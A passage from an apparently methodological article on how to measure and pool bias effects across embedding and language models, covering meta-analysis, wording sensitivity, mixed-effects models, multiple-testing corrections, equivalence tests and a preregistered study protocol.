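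The multiplier *t* comes from the *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, it is 12.7 with three models, 2.8 with six and 2.1 with 19, so a study of three models can predict very little.

The next table compares two invented sets of six models. In both, the mean change in the gap is −0.02 and each model's standard error is 0.01.

| Changes in the six models | τ | 95% interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval |
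|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03, −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01, −0.01 | 0 | −0.028 to −0.012 | −0.031 to −0.009 |
| −0.06, −0.05, −0.04, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.037 | −0.051 to 0.011 | −0.13 to 0.09 |

In the first set, the context should also reduce the gap in a new model of the same kind. In the second, it could reduce the gap a lot or widen it. An analysis that assumed one true effect for all models would give the same interval, −0.028 to −0.012, for both sets.

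Uriot's results resemble the second set. Uriot doesn't report standard errors for individual models, so we have to use a simpler calculation that treats the 19 changes in the gender correlation as a plain sample. By this calculation, the correlation in a comparable new model could fall by as much as 0.58 or rise by as much as 0.32, and it would rise in about a quarter of such models. Some of this spread is measurement noise, because a correlation based on 48 occupations can have a standard error of about 0.14.

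These intervals also have weaknesses. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that the prediction interval assumes normally distributed effects and uses the *t* distribution as an ad hoc adjustment for uncertainty in τ². *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a simulation study of both kinds of interval, notes that conventional confidence intervals can look more precise than they are.

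Raw differences in similarity aren't comparable between models, so researchers also need to put the changes on a common scale before pooling them. The range between the two affirmative contexts can serve as the scale if it isn't close to zero.

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, brought random-effects meta-analysis to the measurement of bias in embeddings. They ran WEAT on word vectors from Reddit sentences, drew 10,000 random combinations of sentences for each test, and pooled the effect sizes within each of four older models. Their results show how bias varies between contexts within a model, not between models.

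Guo and Caliskan's p-values depend partly on how many samples they drew. Five results that were not significant with 1,000 samples became significant with 10,000, although the effect sizes changed by less than 0.1. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate for the same model and word lists, but it provides no evidence about other models or words. Anyone who adapts their formulas should also change the variance term. They use the variance of the association differences for each sample, but the method requires the squared standard error of the effect size.

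### Opposite effects and related models

An average effect near zero can mean that no model showed an effect, or that large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. With 1,000 samples, Guo and Caliskan's test of whether models associate science with men and the arts with women gave effect sizes of 0.32 in ELMo, −0.07 in BERT, 0.26 in GPT and −0.16 in GPT-2. The average is 0.09, although the associations matched the stereotype in ELMo and GPT and were reversed in BERT and GPT-2.

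Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *PowerBench*. They sent 24 language models requests, in eight languages, for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and recorded how often the models refused. Averaged over the models, refusal rates differed by at most 5 percentage points between languages. The differences within individual models were much larger. For requests to take power away from someone, the odds ratio between a model's most and least refused languages was about twice what chance would produce. The models' rankings of the languages by refusal rate barely agreed, so most of the differences disappeared in the average.

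To detect such effects, Martorell and colleagues also tested the size of each model's bias regardless of direction. To do the same for context injection, the researcher averages the absolute change in each model's gap over models and compares it with the average after randomly flipping the signs of the changes for individual words. If the absolute changes are larger than chance would produce but the mean signed change is close to zero, the context has an effect that depends on the model.

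All these methods count each model as separate evidence. But developers often start from the same base model, train on the same public data or release several sizes of one model. Myntti and colleagues, for example, avoided two popular question sets because developers had reportedly trained the tested models on them. Related models may share a stereotype and respond to a sentence in the same way.

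Uriot's results contain signs of this. Two models had almost identical baseline correlations for gender (0.54 and 0.54), wealth (0.52 and 0.52) and age (0.55 and 0.54). If the results follow the order of Uriot's list, these are bge-large-en-v1.5 and ember-v1. If so, the gender correlation also fell in all eight of the models that ranked highest on MTEB, by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.02 in the other 11. The effect may therefore occur mainly in one type of model. This would fit Uriot's view that better models respond more to context, but these eight models also started with more bias, which left more room for a reduction.

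Under the formula used earlier for related jobs, five models whose changes have a correlation of 0.8 with one another count as about 1.2 independent models. If five of the 14 models in which the gender correlation fell were related closely enough to count as one, the split would be 10 to four and the p-value would be 0.18.

Researchers can choose one model from each family, average the results within families, or resample whole families in the bootstrap. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) combined the results of related models and ran a separate regression for each family. Models from different families can also be connected. In *PowerBench*, the language rankings of models from the same developer country agreed slightly more than those of models from different countries, even though the models came from many companies.

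### Wording as a sample

The case for testing several wordings is at least as strong as the case for testing several models. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models on 11 datasets with 38 to 45 instructions for each. Three language models wrote the instructions, which averaged about eight words. In a manual check of 100 instructions, all were suitable for their tasks.

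Kostiuk and Enevoldsen measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of a model's scores divided by their mean. Each model's median sensitivity was between 2% and 6%, but some combinations of model and task reached 30% to 45%. These extreme values all came from the BGE series, whose default instruction on the benchmark is about searching for relevant passages, even when the task is to classify film reviews.

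Each of the six models could rank first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst, even bge-small, the weakest on the reported scores. This is the largest effect that choosing instructions for every model could have on the ranking. When only one model used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults, the two leading models stayed in the top two places. Most of the published benchmark scores were above the median for the instructions tested, so a single published score tends to overstate a model's performance.

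These results concern accuracy, and the models had at most about 0.6 billion parameters. But two of them, bge-large-en-v1.5 and multilingual-e5-large-instruct, were also in Uriot's study. If reasonable rewordings can noticeably change these models' task performance, the effect of one five-word sentence on a small difference in similarity may not hold for other sentences with the same meaning. The results also weaken any claim that depends on MTEB rankings, including the claim that higher-ranked models respond better to context.

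Bias scores can change when researchers reword the test sentences. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, showed this for RoBERTa on four tasks. They reworded templates from earlier studies while keeping the meaning similar, for example by changing "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". On sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about gender bias. Across the tasks, changes in average bias measures ranged from an 81% decrease to a 162% increase.

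In 12 of the 13 changed verdicts, the result only moved between significant and not significant, which can happen without a significant change in the bias. The direction of the bias reversed in the other one. A fill-in-the-blank task gives stronger evidence that wording matters. With the template "[Person] is [trait]", RoBERTa associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

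More recent models can be steadier across wordings. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked two commercial models to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents, using an original template and four rewordings. Neither model looked less biased only under the original template. GPT-6 Luna gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality under almost every version, but the correlation was near zero (−0.01) when the question used place names and a reversed scale. The model scored very low on another bias measure because it rated nearly every place close to 5, which is a form of compression.

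A study of context injection needs to vary the debiasing context as well as the baseline text. *BiasLab* (2026) draws the opening and closing phrases of its questions at random from matched pools, so no model or language gets a systematically different set. Similarly, for context injection, one pool could contain debiasing contexts such as "The gender of this person is not stated" and "This could be a man or a woman", each with its own placebo.

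### Separating models, words and wordings

Once a study has several models, words and wordings, a mixed-effects model can estimate how much each contributes to the variation. Let δ be the change from the placebo to the debiasing context for model *m*, tested word *j* and wording *v*. Let *t*ⱼ be ½ for female-typed jobs and −½ for male-typed ones. Then

$$\delta_{mjv}=(\beta+a_m+c_v)+(\gamma+g_m+h_v)\,t_j+b_j+\varepsilon_{mjv}$$

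The first bracket is the common shift, which can differ by model and wording. The second is the change in the stereotype gap. Its average is γ, and *g*ₘ and *h*ᵥ are how far model *m* and wording *v* depart from that average. *b*ⱼ is a job's own tendency to move, and ε is the remaining noise. A negative γ means the gap shrinks on average. The standard deviation of *g*ₘ has the same role as τ in the meta-analysis.

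The analysis needs the terms *g*ₘ and *h*ᵥ because without them it assumes that every model and wording changes the gap by the same amount, which makes the result look too precise. Martorell and colleagues included a term like *g*ₘ whenever the factor they tested varied within models. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) included a term for each prompt because the same prompts appeared in six languages, and treating the 14,988 scores as independent would have produced too many false positives.

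The formula also shows why more models can't make up for having only one wording. If the study has *M* models and *V* wordings, and the tested words are fixed, the variance of the estimated average change is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_h^2}{V}$$

Suppose that the effect has a standard deviation of 0.03 between models and 0.02 between wordings.

| Models | Wordings | Standard error of the average change |
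|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 19 | 10 | 0.009 |

Going from 19 models to 100 barely reduces the standard error, while going from one wording to ten cuts it by more than half. With only one wording, σₕ cannot be estimated. Leaving it out would give a standard error of 0.007 for the first row, a third of the true figure. If some wordings work only in certain models, that adds another source of variation, which requires its own term.

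The measured effect may vary more between test words than between models. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence the judgments of 12 language models, differences between test items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in bias scores and differences between models for 2.6%. Most of the variance had other sources, and the proportions may not apply to embeddings, but they are a reason to put some effort into longer word lists instead of more models.

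### Many tests and claims of no effect

Testing 19 models on three subjects produces 57 p-values. If the context did nothing, about three of them would still fall below 0.05. Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, which suits a few main hypotheses. For a long list of individual models, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more practical. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and it misses fewer real effects. With *m* tests, it finds the largest rank *i* for which

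$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\times 0.05$$

and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. Martorell and colleagues used this method, while *Safety Alignment Illusion* used Holm's for its comparisons between languages and added Benjamini–Hochberg as a check.

Showing that a context has no effect requires an equivalence test, because a high p-value, corrected or not, isn't evidence of no effect. The test extends the earlier check on search quality to changes in both directions. It uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a decrease of Δ or more and the other to rule out an increase of Δ or more, where the margin Δ is the smallest change that matters. If both are significant at the 5% level, the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ.

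Uriot's conclusion that there is little effect can serve as an example. Suppose a change of less than 0.10 in the correlation is too small to matter.

| | 90% interval for the mean change | Within ±0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.22 to −0.05 | No |
| Wealth | −0.16 to 0.04 | No |
| Age | −0.099 to −0.016 | Yes, narrowly |

Only the result for age supports the verdict. Its interval also excludes zero, so the change could be both real and too small to matter. For gender, there appears to be a drop that may well exceed the margin, and the result for wealth is inconclusive. These intervals treat the models as independent and include the effect of adding any sentence, so they can't show whether the debiasing context itself works. With a margin of 0.09, the result for age wouldn't support the verdict either, so researchers must set the margin before they see the results.

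### A protocol fixed in advance

A study has many choices that could tilt the outcome, including the models, words, wordings, measure and margin. Researchers can limit this freedom by publishing a dated plan before they compute any bias scores. A short plan for gender could have these steps:

1. Define the kind of model the claim covers, choose models from as many separate families as possible, and record their exact versions.
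2. Fix the lists of occupations and group words, with at least 20 occupations of each type and some neutral ones.
3. Write at least ten debiasing contexts, each with a placebo context of the same length and form, and test them both before and after the baseline text.
4. Name the net change in the stereotype gap as the main measure, scaled by the range between the affirmative contexts.
5. Set the smallest change that matters and the largest acceptable loss in search quality.
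6. Fit the mixed-effects model, with a term for model family, and report the mean change, the variation between models and wordings, and the prediction interval.
7. Use Holm's correction for the main tests and Benjamini–Hochberg for results on individual models.
8. Publish the association difference for every model, word and wording, including those where the context failed.

The plan should also state which conclusion each result would support:

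| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The whole prediction interval is below zero | The context will probably reduce the gap in a comparable new model |
| Only the confidence interval for the mean is below zero | The context helps on average, but users need to test their own model |
| The 90% interval for the mean is within the margin, and models vary little | The context makes no important difference in models of this kind |
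| The 90% interval for the mean is within the margin, but models vary widely | The effect depends on the model, and the average is a poor guide |
| None of these | The study is too small or too noisy to decide |

If more than one row applies, the study should report each one, because a context can reduce the gap reliably but by too little to matter.
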